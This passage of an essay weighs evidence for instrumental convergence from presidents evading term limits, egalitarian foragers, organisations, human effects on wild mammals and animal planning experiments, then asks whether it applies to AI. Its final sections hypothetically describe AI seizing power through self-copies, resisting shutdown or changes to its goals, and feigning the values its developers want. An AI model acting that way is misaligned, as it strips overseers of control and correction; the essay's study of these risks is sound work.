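Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, surveyed countries whose constitutions have limited presidential terms at any time since 2000. In 106 countries, they found 234 terms that had expired by August 2018 and 60 attempts to get round the limit, two-thirds of which succeeded. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their final term tried to stay in office, and the share was about half outside the strongest democracies.

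None of these presidents simply ignored the constitution. The table gives the main method in each attempt.

| Main method | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 60% |
| Getting the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 83% |
| Installing a successor whom the president hoped to control | 6 | 33% |
| Adopting a new constitution and counting terms afresh | 5 | 100% |
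| Delaying the election | 3 | 100% |

The leaders who tried to stay in office were all men, and most were not coup leaders. In 46 of the 60 attempts, the leader had first come to power through a democratic election. Attempts usually failed because large numbers of people resisted, as in Burkina Faso, where protesters burned down the national legislature. Courts more often helped the president than stopped him.

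*Overstaying Their Welcome* (Grothe and Vaughan, 2026), a more recent count from Freedom House, found at least 36 countries where the current head of state has changed the rules to remain in power or benefited from such a change. Over 85% of these leaders govern countries that Freedom House rates Not Free. One of them is Yoweri Museveni, who took power in Uganda in 1986 and blamed the country's problems on "leaders who want to overstay in power". Uganda's parliament has since removed both the term limit and the age limit for presidents, and Museveni is still in office at 81. The count covers only leaders still in power, so it doesn't measure what share of presidents try to stay.

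Some presidents who left on time had wanted to stay. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana admitted that he had, but said he did nothing about it because he knew he would fail. Versteeg and colleagues therefore didn't count him among the 60. *Holding the Line*, an article from the National Democratic Institute, lists 16 countries in sub-Saharan Africa that had consistently respected their term limits by January 2026, and 20 that had circumvented or removed them. But the 16 include Malawi, Nigeria, Senegal and Zambia, where presidents tried to stay and other people stopped them. Zambia's president couldn't get the term limit changed even though his party held 87% of the seats in parliament.

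The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2024) describes a trend towards respecting term limits between 2000 and 2015, which has since reversed. The reversal seems more likely to have happened because presidents came to expect less resistance than because they suddenly became greedier.

The United States offers a better example of restraint. It had no legal limit on presidential terms until after Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. Earlier presidents still limited themselves to two terms for over 140 years, although several considered a third, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Terms and Tenure*. However, few of them faced the choice, because only seven of the 31 presidents from 1789 to 1933 served two consecutive terms (Congressional Research Service, 2009).

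If most people who could keep power gave it up, that would count strongly against Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The evidence on term limits doesn't show that most do, because about half of the presidents outside the strongest democracies tried to stay, and some of the others probably saw no chance of success. But it doesn't confirm Catastrophic Goal Pursuit either. Someone who wants a third term in one country may not want permanent control over everyone, and we don't know how many of the presidents who left could have stayed.

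It is also hard to tell why presidents want to stay. One may want to finish a railway, another to protect his family's fortune, and a third to avoid prosecution for what he did in office. Staying in power would help all three, which is what Goal Pursuit predicts. But a president who wanted power for its own sake would also try to amend the constitution.

### Whether rulers are a special kind of person

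People who become president are not a random sample of the population. *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* points out that the rewards and privileges of rank motivate people to seek dominance for their own advantage. Those who most want these rewards and privileges are probably more likely to spend years pursuing high office.

This could make a large difference. If only one person in 100 would try to keep power indefinitely, but such people were 50 times as likely as anyone else to become president, they would make up about a third of presidents. So the finding that a third of presidents try to stay is compatible with a population in which hardly anyone would try to.

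If rulers differ from other people mainly in how much they enjoy power, their behaviour fits Pinker's explanation better than Bostrom's, because they act on an intrinsic motive. But the main difference may instead be that they have larger goals. A woman who wants to redesign a country's schools needs much more power than one who wants to teach a good lesson, even if neither enjoys giving orders. Selection could also work against people who enjoy power, since voters and parties may reject candidates who seem too fond of it.

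Ideally, we would study people who got power without seeking it. Heirs come closest. Faure Gnassingbé came to power in Togo in 2005 after his father died. In 2024, as Grothe and Vaughan describe, the national assembly replaced the presidential system with a parliamentary one, and he moved to a new post with sweeping authority and no term limit. He didn't have to fight for power, but he grew up in a ruler's family, so he isn't a typical person either.

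### Bands that hold down their leaders

Many small groups of nomadic hunter-gatherers have no ruler. Their leaders have little authority, and the men, at least, live more or less as political equals. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that these groups do have a hierarchy, but a reversed one, in which the followers jointly dominate anyone who tries to lead them too firmly. If he is right, these groups are weaker evidence than they seem that people can do without domination.

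They usually do this with criticism, ridicule or disobedience, but sometimes they kill. Extracts from Boehm's paper, posted on the P2P Foundation's website, give several examples. A !Kung community in southern Africa may execute "extremely aggressive men". The Yaruro of South America killed a chief who had made his own deals with outsiders. Among the Hadza of East Africa, a man who is bullied can kill the bully with little risk to himself, because he can do it by stealth.

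This evidence may mean either that most people don't want to dominate others and the group has to deal with a few who do, or that many people want to and the others stop them. Boehm favours the second reading. In *Interactions of Culture and Natural Selection in the Upper Paleolithic*, he describes egalitarian foragers as "just as hierarchically inclined" as people who live under chiefs or states. He suggests that weapons made rebellion safer by letting weaker men kill from a distance, and that language let victims report bullies and the group agree on what to do about them.

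The killings show that some men tried to dominate their groups, but not that most men wanted to. Most people in a village may lock their doors even if it has only one thief. Nor does peaceful equality show that people lack the desire to dominate. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* (Calmettes and Weiss, 2017) presents a mathematical model of a population in which everyone is selfish, wants to dominate and resents being dominated. As their capacity for language grows, gossip helps them form coalitions against whoever is on top, and the population suddenly becomes egalitarian. Calmettes and Weiss assumed the desire to dominate, so their model isn't evidence that people have it, but it does show that people with that desire could still end up as equals.

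A simple calculation shows why they might prefer this. Suppose a band has 20 men, each of whom would gain 10 units of value by ruling and lose 2 by being ruled. If each is equally likely to become ruler, each man's expected value from having a ruler is 10 × 1/20 − 2 × 19/20, or −1.4. He does better if nobody rules, so he has good reason to help hold down would-be leaders even though he would enjoy ruling.

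If this is roughly how the bands work, they support Goal Pursuit more than they count against it. Men with different plans for their lives all try to stop anyone from gaining power over them, because a bully could interfere with any of those plans. This also fits the finding by Lammers and colleagues that people seek powerful positions largely to gain autonomy.

Some anthropologists have explained the equality by foragers' circumstances rather than their desires. People who frequently move camp can't accumulate much wealth, and nobody can easily control food that is scattered and unpredictable. Power over others would then bring a forager little, which is one of the conditions under which Bostrom wouldn't expect an agent to seek resources. Boehm replied that this can't be the whole explanation, because some settled gardeners and herders are egalitarian too.

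Foragers have not always been equal either. *Whither dominance* reports Singh and Glowacki's objection that our ancestors lived in many kinds of social structure. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* mentions archaeological signs of slavery on the Pacific Northwest coast. So equality among foragers seems to depend on circumstances, which makes it less likely that people have no wish to dominate.

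Both readings could be partly true. The primatologist Richard Wrangham has proposed that groups killed so many domineering men over the generations that natural selection made humans less aggressive. *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* quotes his admission that nobody can measure how often such killings happened. *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* lists several rival explanations, including that females chose less aggressive mates. Even if Wrangham is right, the men killed were those quick to react with violence, and their killers had to plan together in secret. The process may therefore have made people less hot-tempered without making them any less likely to pursue power by calculation.

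If people don't want to dominate others, we would expect them to show restraint even when nobody can stop them. The evidence on presidents suggests that many rulers don't show restraint, although the people they rule may be different.

### States and companies

Organisations with very different aims seek many of the same means. A brewery, a hospital and a missionary society all raise money, recruit staff and defend their legal rights. Monarchies and republics both collect taxes, and nearly all keep armed forces, although Costa Rica has had no army since 1948. Goal Pursuit predicts this pattern.

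In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun used companies and governments to support his side. He described them as superhuman entities whose aims people have long corrected through law, though he admitted that this occasionally fails. Bengio said that very powerful companies often act immorally within the law, and he wanted no person, company or AI to have too much power. LeCun's point is a good reason to think that people can restrain powerful organisations, but there would be less need to restrain them if they didn't tend to seek too much power.

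Competition could produce the same pattern even if nobody ever thought about why resources are useful. A brewery that brings in no money closes, and a state that can't defend itself may lose its territory to a neighbour. After a while, most of the surviving organisations will be good at gathering resources.

We can partly separate these explanations by looking at organisations that competition has hardly affected. The founders of a new company usually look for money before they have sold anything, because they can't make their product without it. Competition hasn't had time to remove founders who don't look for money, so reasoning about means is the better explanation. Some charitable foundations have enough money to carry on indefinitely, but choose to spend it all by a fixed date and close. They treat money and survival only as means to a task they expect to finish.

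Other organisations continue after they have achieved their purpose. A charity that has helped to eliminate a disease may look for another one to fight because its staff care about the new disease, or because they want to keep their jobs. An organisation's behaviour depends on the motives of the people in it, so it is hard to treat that behaviour as a separate test of the hypothesis.

### Humanity and other mammals

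Animals can't vote, riot or form a coalition against us, so how people treat them is some evidence of what people do when those they harm can't resist.

*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly the same as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. The Weizmann Institute of Science, where much of the research took place, puts wild mammals at 60 million tonnes. Humans and domesticated mammals, most of them livestock, therefore make up about 95% of the total. Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025) likewise puts the wild share at roughly 5%.

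These figures exaggerate how much people have taken from other mammals. Even if wild mammals still weighed 200 million tonnes, humans and domesticated mammals would make up 85% of the total, because their numbers have grown so much. Our World in Data explains that farming greatly increased the total mass of mammals on Earth, so people and livestock didn't replace wild mammals one for one. Estimates for the distant past are also very uncertain, according to *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*.

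Only about 2% of marine mammal species have gone extinct, but wild marine mammals have declined by about 70% since the 1850s. Milo (2025) estimates that industrial fishing and whaling have halved the movement of marine animals, calculated from their mass and how far they travel.

Hardly anyone intended this overall result. It was a by-product of billions of separate decisions, such as a farmer clearing a wood to grow wheat, a whaler selling oil to pay his rent, or a family having six children. People with many different goals wanted the same land, food and energy, and animals lost much of what they needed as a result. This supports Goal Pursuit. It also shows that one group can take a great deal of power from another without planning to.

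However, some of this behaviour has little to do with reasoning about means. People eat and have children largely because of intrinsic motives, and rabbits also multiply when they have enough food and few predators. Clearing land for crops is a better example of an instrumental goal than population growth. It is also unclear how much of people's treatment of animals is due to the animals' weakness and how much to indifference. Most people care far more about a neighbour than about a vole, so they might treat powerless humans much better than powerless voles.

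### Choosing the agent

The verdict on the hypothesis depends on whether we treat a person, an organisation or the whole species as the agent.

The objection is strongest if the agent is a person. Most people don't try to rule anybody, and even among presidents outside the strongest democracies, about half didn't try to stay in office. The best reason to treat the person as the agent is that the hypothesis is about agents with goals and plans, and people clearly have both. A disadvantage is that the few people with a real chance of ruling others are an unusual group.

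If the agent is an organisation, Goal Pursuit looks much stronger, because organisations with very different aims nearly all seek resources. Organisations are also far more capable than individuals and can last for centuries, so they may be a better guide to what powerful agents do. But competition and their members' motives could explain much of this resource-seeking.

If we treat humanity as a single agent, the evidence seems to favour even Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, since one species has gained enormous power over the others. Humanity is also the only known example of a group that is far more intelligent than all those around it. But humanity has no single goal and makes no decisions, so it isn't an agent in the sense the hypothesis requires. It is also only one case, whereas individual people provide billions.

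The evidence about other species is more useful if we treat the person as the agent and ask how people behave towards those who can't resist them. A farmer who clears a wood has goals, makes a plan and takes what he needs from creatures that can't stop him. He may also be a considerate neighbour who has never wanted to be mayor. Critics and defenders of instrumental convergence should both take into account what he did to the wood as well as how he treats his neighbours and how modest his ambitions are among people.

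## Testing the claim on animals

LeCun's best argument against instrumental convergence, which he made in the 2019 debate, is about orangutans. They are clever and live mostly alone, but he said they don't dominate one another. He concluded that instrumental subgoals must drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in objectives do.

The argument depends on LeCun's unstated premise that dominating others would help an orangutan get what it wants. If it wouldn't, an orangutan that ignores its neighbours is doing what instrumental convergence predicts. The argument also requires that orangutans can work out that dominance would help, because an animal can't choose a means that has never occurred to it. Finally, it requires that orangutans don't dominate one another.

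### How orangutans compete

The claim isn't true of male orangutans. Zador and LeCun acknowledge in *Scientific American* that competing males "occasionally fight for access to females", but this understates how common fighting is. At Gunung Palung, a national park in Indonesian Borneo, 81% of the males that researchers had followed for at least five days had wounds from other orangutans (Knott, Scott and colleagues, 2019, *Possible Male Infanticide in Wild Orangutans and a Re-evaluation of Infanticide Risk*).

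Some adult male orangutans grow large cheek pads, called flanges, and can reach twice the size of males without them. In *Flanged males have higher reproductive success in a completely wild orangutan population*, Scott, Banes and colleagues (2024) studied encounters in the same park in which a second male approached a male and female who were together. Unflanged males lost their place beside the female in 60% of these encounters, while flanged males lost theirs in 10%, and never to an unflanged male. This is dominance in the ordinary sense of priority access to mates. Males of both kinds also force females to mate. *No More Sneaking Around*, a review of how scientists have described this behaviour, cites a 1985 study in which small males used force in 144 of their 151 matings and large males in 13 of 28.

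How far a male orangutan can dominate depends on his circumstances. At Gunung Palung, females are so spread out that no male could keep them to himself. Scott and colleagues could identify the fathers of five infants there from 2009 to 2014, and found that four flanged males had fathered them. The researchers watched flanged males for over 3,400 hours and saw only six interactions between them. But at Tanjung Puting, also in Borneo, where people put out food for orangutans, one flanged male monopolised paternity. Scott and colleagues suggest that feeding stations gather females in one place, where a single male can control access to them. On Sumatra, according to *Variation in developmental arrest among male orangutans*, the dominant male in an area has almost all the matings with a fertile female for weeks at a time, and is likely to chase away rivals who call to attract her.

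Males can also fight little because they have already settled who is dominant. Researchers at Suaq, on Sumatra, rarely see injured orangutans, and *Active self-treatment of a facial wound with a biologically active plant* attributes this to plentiful food, social tolerance and fairly stable hierarchies. It also describes Rakus, a male who had recently grown his flanges when the area had no clearly dominant male. He seemed to be trying to become dominant, and fought with other flanged males. An observer who saw only the quieter years might have concluded that the males at Suaq had no interest in rank.

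Female orangutans fit LeCun's description much better. Knott and colleagues recorded 97 incidents of aggression between females in 7,041 follows (periods of tracking one animal, usually for a day), and none involved physical contact. Killings are so rare that researchers had never observed a lethal attack among orangutans until a young female and her male partner killed an older female in Borneo, according to Scientific American's *Deadly Orangutan Attack*.

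But females do compete for space. Knott, Beaudrot and colleagues (2008), in *Female-Female Competition in Bornean Orangutans*, analysed more than 22,300 hours of observation and found that females actively avoid one another. Their core areas overlap less than their wider ranges do, and there is preliminary evidence that they defend these core areas. A female with her own patch of forest probably has little use for authority over her neighbours. According to *Rates of agonism among female primates*, biologists expect animals to fight mainly over resources that are valuable and concentrated enough for a few individuals to keep from the rest. Where resources aren't like this, we should expect peace among clever animals whether or not they reason about means.

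### Female and male elephants

Zador and LeCun's other example is the Asian elephant. They write that females live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. They conclude from elephants and orangutans that dominance-seeking goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. Comparing the sexes is sensible because male and female elephants are presumably about equally clever, so intelligence is unlikely to explain the difference in behaviour.

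Their description of the females is roughly right. de Silva, Schmid and Wittemyer (2016), in *Fission–fusion Processes Weaken Dominance Networks Of Female Asian Elephants*, compared wild female Asian elephants with African savannah elephants, whose older females usually dominate younger ones. The Asian females had weak hierarchies, and younger females won against older ones more often than they did among the African elephants. However, another elephant researcher told Mongabay (2016) that two elephants who seem to ignore each other may have established which is dominant by scent, slight changes of posture or sounds too low for humans to hear.

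To explain the difference between the two kinds of elephant, de Silva and colleagues point to the richer habitat of the Asian population they studied. Its groups constantly split up and merge again, which makes rank hard to enforce, perhaps because a female who is losing a contest can eat elsewhere. Both kinds eat a wide range of plants, and nobody has suggested that the African ones are cleverer or more ambitious. The researchers expect more conflict if people confine elephants to smaller areas. If they are right, these females are peaceful partly because they have enough room, much as people in the studies by Lammers and colleagues wanted less power once they had autonomy.

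Some evidence supports the claim about testosterone. Male Asian elephants periodically enter musth, a reproductive state in which they signal that they are ready to mate. *Social Behavior and Group Formation in Male Asian Elephants (Elephas maximus)* explains that musth begins with a surge in androgens, the group of hormones that includes testosterone. *Males have more aggressive and less sociable personalities than females* found that people rated males in a semi-captive population as more aggressive than females on average, although aggression varied equally widely in both sexes.

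But males and females also differ in what they can gain by winning. A male who drives off his rivals may father several calves, while a female who drives off another female may get only a slightly better place to graze. Hormones and rewards could therefore both make males compete more than females, and we can't tell from the comparison which has the larger effect.

Bonobos, close relatives of chimpanzees, are evidence against a simple link between dominance and testosterone. Female bonobos form coalitions, and *Drivers of female power in bonobos* reports that 85% of these coalitions' attacks were against males. Some of these attacks cause severe injuries. Females gain power over males through their allies, so they don't need more testosterone than males.

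### Why dominance is a poor measure

Zador and LeCun are right that intelligence doesn't by itself create a desire to dominate. If male orangutans fight because evolution gave them an intrinsic motive to do so, and females lack that motive, then neither the males' fighting nor the females' peacefulness is evidence of whether they reason about means. LeCun therefore can't use peaceful orangutans as evidence against instrumental convergence, nor can its defenders use violent chimpanzees as evidence for it.

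Aggression doesn't reliably show which animals have power or are trying to get it. *Risk-taking incentives predict aggression heuristics in female gorillas* reports that about 42% of the aggression between females came from the lower-ranking of the two, although female gorillas can rarely improve their rank by fighting. The study attributes this aggression to the animals' needs and social circumstances at the time.

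We would learn more from how animals treat things that are useful to them only as means. If the reasoning behind instrumental convergence applies to animals, an animal that can plan should acquire generally useful things before it needs them, even without an instinct to do so, and should lose interest once they stop being useful. Squirrels burying nuts in autumn don't pass this test, because they do it by instinct, even before their first winter.

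### Apes, ravens and jays that prepare for later

In experiments published in 2006, Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call tested five bonobos and five orangutans. The apes first learned to use a tool to get a reward out of an apparatus. Then, with the apparatus visible but out of reach, they could choose from two tools that would work and six objects that wouldn't. After a few minutes they had to go to a waiting room, and a keeper cleared away whatever they had left behind. An hour later they could return, but they could use the apparatus only if they had taken a suitable tool with them and brought it back.

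The apes did this more often than chance would predict. Some succeeded when they had to keep the tool overnight for 14 hours, and they could also choose correctly when the apparatus was out of sight. So an animal that LeCun himself cites as not seeking dominance can look after something it has no immediate use for, apparently because it will be useful later.

Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath published similar results for five ravens in 2017. The ravens learned to open a box by dropping a stone into it, and to exchange a token with a person for food. When the box was absent, they had to pick the stone from a tray of objects and keep it until the box came back. They succeeded in roughly eight out of ten trials, and they also did well when they had to wait 17 hours. Ravens don't use tools in the wild, so an instinct for saving tools is unlikely to explain these results. The ravens also often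 passed up a small treat and took the stone or token, which they could use to get better food later.

This bears on LeCun's claim that instrumental subgoals are weaker than built-in objectives. A raven's desire for food is about as built-in as a desire can be, yet a raven could pass up a treat right in front of it for an object that was valuable only as a means. An instrumental goal gets its strength from the goal it serves. A father who needs a car to get his sick child to hospital wants the car desperately, even if he has no interest in cars. So instrumental goals needn't be weak, although they often will be in animals that can't see far enough ahead to connect a means with what they want.

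Western scrub jays store food by instinct, but they may plan where to store it. Caroline Raby and colleagues tested this in 2007 by shutting jays in each of two compartments on alternate mornings. Only one compartment ever had breakfast in it. After each bird had been in each compartment three times, the researchers gave it nuts one evening and let it store them in either. The jays put about three times as many in the compartment without breakfast. In a second experiment, each compartment had a different food for breakfast, and the jays tended to store in each the food it lacked.

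Psychologists disagree about whether any of these animals were planning. The main alternative explanation is that they had learned an association. A raven may come to like a stone a little more each time it produces food, until the raven picks up stones because it likes them rather than because it is thinking about tomorrow's box. Jonathan Redshaw and colleagues raised this kind of objection soon after the raven results appeared. In 2018, Johan Lind showed that a computer model that learned only by association, and could not imagine the future, could reproduce much of what the apes and ravens did. The jays may have stored nuts in one compartment because they associated that compartment with being hungry, and they may also tend to spread different foods around.

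Mulcahy and Call had tried to deal with the objection that the apes had only learned to associate the tool with food. In one control experiment, the apes got food just for bringing the right tool back, with no apparatus to use it on, and they did worse. If association were the whole explanation, we might have expected them to do equally well. But ten apes and five ravens are small samples, and an animal may combine some foresight with a learned liking for the tool.

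The dispute matters here because it involves the same distinction as wanting money for what it will buy versus loving money for itself. A raven that takes the stone because it expects to see the box again has an instrumental goal, but if it has merely come to like stones, training has given it an intrinsic motive. Researchers could help to distinguish these explanations by letting a raven learn, without handling the stone again, that the box now opens only with a stick. A raven that was planning should switch to the stick at once, while one that had come to like stones should keep choosing them for a while.

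Even if all these animals were planning, the experiments would support only part of Goal Pursuit. Each animal saved a particular thing for a particular use, as a person might keep a train ticket for one journey. Instrumental convergence is about things more like money, which people with very different goals all want. To test for it in ravens, researchers could find out what each bird most wants, such as a certain food, a toy or time with a companion. They could then offer one kind of token that can be exchanged for any of these. If ravens with different preferences all saved this token and ignored tokens that could be exchanged for nothing, they would be converging on the same means.

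### Pigeons that prefer a choice

Having several options is useful for many goals, so a preference for choice looks like a promising sign of convergence. Charles Catania and Terje Sagvolden tested pigeons for it in 1980. A pigeon could peck either of two keys. One led to a stage where several keys would produce food, and the other to a stage where only one would. The pigeon had to wait equally long for the food in both stages, so the extra keys gave it no advantage. The pigeons still preferred the stage where they had a choice.

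Lauren Leotti, Sheena Iyengar and Kevin Ochsner reviewed research of this kind in 2010 and described similar preferences in rats, monkeys and people. They argued that the need for control is biological and probably innate. In the payment experiments by Freundt and colleagues, people paid partly to stop another person from choosing for them. The pigeons had no such person to stop, so they must have liked something about having the options.

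Catania and Sagvolden suggested how such a preference could have evolved. Food can disappear because a competitor eats it or for other reasons, and a bird that feeds where there are two sources still has one when the other fails. Over many generations, birds drawn to such places would have left more offspring, even if none of them thought about why a second source was useful. In a made-up example where each source independently fails one day in ten, having a second source reduces the days a bird goes hungry from about 36 a year to about four.

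If this is right, the preference supports Goal Realization, because options must have been useful in enough situations for evolution to favour animals that like them. But it doesn't show that animals work out the value of options for themselves. The pigeons preferred a choice when it was useless, which suggests an intrinsic motive. The preference is also less likely to depend on sophisticated reasoning because pigeons, rats and people share it. The players of *Little Alchemy 2* may also have been acting partly on an inherited liking for options.

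### Wolves that leave young monkeys alone

In the 2019 *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Zador argued that people overrate violence as a way of solving problems. He said that humans focus on killing other creatures because it is one of the main solutions they default to, but that it is "not a particularly common solution in the natural world". He is right that most animals leave most others alone, but they may do so because it suits them, in which case their restraint is no evidence against instrumental convergence.

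Ethiopian wolves, for example, could easily eat young geladas, large monkeys that graze in herds on the Ethiopian highlands. But Vivek Venkataraman and colleagues reported in 2015 that the wolves walked calmly among the herds and hardly ever attacked. The wolves were hunting rodents, and caught one in 67% of their attempts among geladas, compared with 25% when alone. The grazing monkeys may disturb the rodents or make it harder for them to notice a wolf.

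A wolf that seized an infant gelada would get one large meal, but the herd would probably drive it away and stop tolerating it. If easier hunting among the herd is worth more to the wolf than that meal, it gets more food by leaving the infants alone. We don't know that wolves reason like this. They may have learned from experience that attacking geladas goes badly, or just got used to ignoring them. But their behaviour shows that an animal with a purely selfish goal can live peacefully alongside others for years without caring about them.

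How long such peace would last also matters. If the rodents disappeared, a wolf that tolerated geladas only because they helped it hunt would have no reason to spare their young, while a wolf with an intrinsic aversion to eating monkeys would still leave them alone. As long as there are plenty of rodents, the two wolves would behave the same way.

### What animals can and can't test

Evidence from animals can slightly support Goal Realization. Tools, stored food and second sources of food help animals do better, and animals seem to have evolved a liking for some of these things.

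Of the versions of the claim, Goal Pursuit is the one best tested on animals, but only on animals that can plan. A pigeon that never saved anything for the future wouldn't be a counterexample if it couldn't imagine the future. Apes and corvids (the family that includes ravens and jays) are better subjects, and the experiments mildly support Goal Pursuit, because some of these animals seem to acquire useful things in advance. But we won't know whether animals with different goals converge on the same general-purpose means until someone gives them access to those means.

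Animal behaviour can't be used to test Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Thorstad defines this version by how much power agents would seek, and an animal can't seek more power than it can imagine. Even the most dominant orangutan controls access to only a few females in one stretch of forest, and there is no reason to think he could form the idea of permanently controlling every other orangutan. Neither LeCun nor his opponents can therefore settle the matter by citing orangutans that have never tried to take over Borneo or animals that fight over mates.

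## Deciding whether the evidence carries over to artificial agents

Bostrom's thesis covers all intelligent agents, including people, so human behaviour is direct evidence for or against it. But most people who argue about the thesis want to know what artificial agents will do. Human behaviour is evidence about that only if whatever makes people ambitious or restrained will also affect machines.

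LeCun and Pinker both argue against instrumental convergence, but they make opposite assumptions about whether human behaviour carries over to machines. LeCun mentions Einstein to reassure us about machines, so he assumes that human restraint carries over. Pinker says that machines needn't inherit the motives behind human conquest, so he assumes that human ambition doesn't. Both assumptions could be true, but anyone who makes both needs a reason for treating restraint and ambition differently.

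### Restraint in capable people

Humans are the only general intelligence anyone has observed, and they show that great ability and restraint can go together. One unambitious genius is enough to refute the claim that intelligence always leads to domination, but a single example can't show that restraint is common among all the agents people might build.

In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc imagines being a father to explain how ability and restraint can coexist. He would need some resources and power to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he would always be better off with more. Like Thorstad, Svarc thinks Bostrom's thesis is too weak to imply catastrophe. He argues that getting from the thesis to the destruction of humanity would require showing that, for a wide range of plausible goals, seeking power is an AI's best way to get what it wants overall, even if this destroys humanity.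 He finds that claim much less plausible than the thesis itself.

Svarc adds that more capable agents often have more varied goals, so a very powerful AI might also want to defer to people, avoid violence or respect proper procedures, though he admits that this is speculation. Adults do have more varied interests than toddlers, but varied goals restrain an agent only if some of them concern other people; a gangster with many interests may still have his rivals killed.

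People who act on someone else's behalf often have interests of their own, which economists call the principal-agent problem. Crawford (2023) points out that this usually leads to politicians taking bribes, doctors prescribing unnecessary procedures and lawyers overcharging, not to anyone taking over the world. The comparison is good because AI systems will also act for people whose goals they may not fully share. But a lawyer couldn't take over the world even if he wanted to. Generals also act on behalf of others, and some use their forces to overthrow the government they serve. Crawford's examples are therefore a better guide to AI systems with about as much power as a lawyer than to ones with as much as a general.

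### Values that people learn

Some researchers who work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, care less about how people behave on average than about how they acquire their values. They think evolution supplied crude rewards, such as pleasure in sweet food, and a brain that learns, and that each person's values then develop from experience. For example, a woman may come to love her husband more than anything, though her genes contain no description of him.

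Some people end up caring about creatures far weaker than themselves, as parents do about babies and many vegans do about animals. There must be an explanation of how this happens, and engineers might be able to use it when designing artificial agents. It might apply even to agents far more capable than humans, just as the principles that keep birds in the air also work for cargo planes, which carry loads no bird could lift.

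A machine might not need our evolutionary history to develop social motives if it learned its values in a similar way to humans. This is the best answer to the objection that evolution gave humans social motives that a machine will lack. Sceptics reply that other researchers have considered the likely mechanisms and concluded that most wouldn't work in a very powerful machine. For example, a strong, healthy woman has a selfish reason to support rules that protect the weak, because she may fall ill. An agent that never expected to be weak wouldn't have that reason. One supporter of studying human values agreed that a person who had held all the power in the world since birth would probably not care much about others.

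Optimists also point to how much people differ in kindness. Halving a group of 1,024 people ten times is enough to single out the kindest, which suggests that engineers who understood where kindness comes from could produce much more of it. But ten halvings could also single out the most ruthless, so the same variation gives some reason to fear that a careless process might produce ruthless agents.

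These researchers think people are worth studying because a working example is better than a guess. They don't conclude from most people's good behaviour that machines will behave well too. Their argument therefore supports LeCun less than it may seem to, since nobody yet knows enough about how people come to care about one another to check whether a machine is learning to do the same.

### Learning from human writing

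Language models are more closely connected to people than most machines are, because developers first train them to predict human-written text. If people learn many of their values from examples, a system that learns from a vast number of human examples might end up with similar values.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, defends this idea with a comparison to faces. Some pessimists fear that an AI could learn nearly everything people value but miss one item, such as their dislike of boredom, and so create a terrible future. Grace answers that people leave out items when they write a list from memory, as a child drawing a face may forget the nose, but systems that learn from many photographs hardly ever produce a face without one. She suggests that the values an AI learns from data might differ from ours by about as much as people's values differ from one another,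 and by less with more data.

Grace's comparison works better for knowing values than for holding them. A novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone, and a system that predicts how both kind and cruel people behave needn't resemble either. Grace mentions the danger of a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the values its developers want. Developers also then train language models to complete tasks, which may change whatever the models learned from human writing.

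Human writing contains ambition as well as restraint. Crawford argues that a model may say it wants wealth or survival because people write such things, and that this doesn't show it would secretly plan to get them. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, similarly explains apparent deception as a model continuing the kind of story it has been given. That may well be right, but a model's modest and considerate answers could be continuations of a story too, so anyone who discounts its talk of power for this reason should also discount its statements that it has no interest in power.

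### Institutions, rivals and copies

People restrain one another. Most hunter-gatherers who bully their band soon face ridicule or harsher punishment, and presidents who want a third term may face mass protests. According to *Alignment is social*, the fundamental alignment challenge of human societies is getting self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others. If societies solve this problem, we can't expect the same good behaviour from an agent outside them. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues say that social norms and institutions don't yet constrain AI systems, whose speed, scale and opacity also make them hard to supervise.

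Grace likewise thinks that particularly evil people mostly behave tolerably because it is in their interest, and that incentives would probably make fewer kinds of agent behave well if the agents were more capable. One reply is that people can build institutions for machines too. Boudry expects well-behaved AI systems to help hunt down rogue ones, so even a very clever machine might be restrained, as people are, partly by rivals of similar strength. The rivals would restrain it less if they were copies of it, since they might share its faults or be willing to cooperate with it.

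The ability to copy itself could make seeking power much more worthwhile for a machine than for a person. A human ruler needs thousands of soldiers and officials who may refuse to obey, and he eventually dies. Versteeg and colleagues found that presidents who try to rule through a chosen successor usually fail. A machine might staff a whole government with copies that wanted exactly what it wanted, and leave power to one of them.

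However, copying also weakens a standard reason for seeking to survive. Russell's robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, but an identical copy can. If the robot cares only about fetching the coffee, it has little reason to resist being switched off as long as a copy stays on. It would still have a reason to protect the copies as a group, and to stop anyone from changing what they all want.

Machines may also lack some of the reasons people have for wanting power. Lammers and colleagues found that people seek powerful positions largely to gain autonomy. An artificial agent that didn't want autonomy might accept instructions as long as they didn't interfere with its goal. Differences between people and machines can therefore make human evidence misleading about machines' ambition as well as their restraint.

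### One origin for billions of people

People share ancestors, a brain design and most of the problems that evolution prepared them for, so billions of people aren't billions of independent tests. Studying many of them tells you hardly anything more about artificial agents than studying one does.

The ancestors of apes and ravens diverged more than 300 million years ago, yet both seem able to save a useful object for later. If they really plan, then preparing means in advance isn't limited to humans and their close relatives. But natural selection shaped ravens too, so we can't infer from them what a mind that didn't evolve would do.

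A shared origin is also less of a problem when we compare people with one another. Whether the average person wants to rule may depend on our ancestry, but presidents try to stay in office more often outside the strongest democracies, which suggests that ambitious agents seek more power when others are less able to stop them. That could be true of a machine even if its ambition were nothing like the average person's.

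### Loose and strict planners

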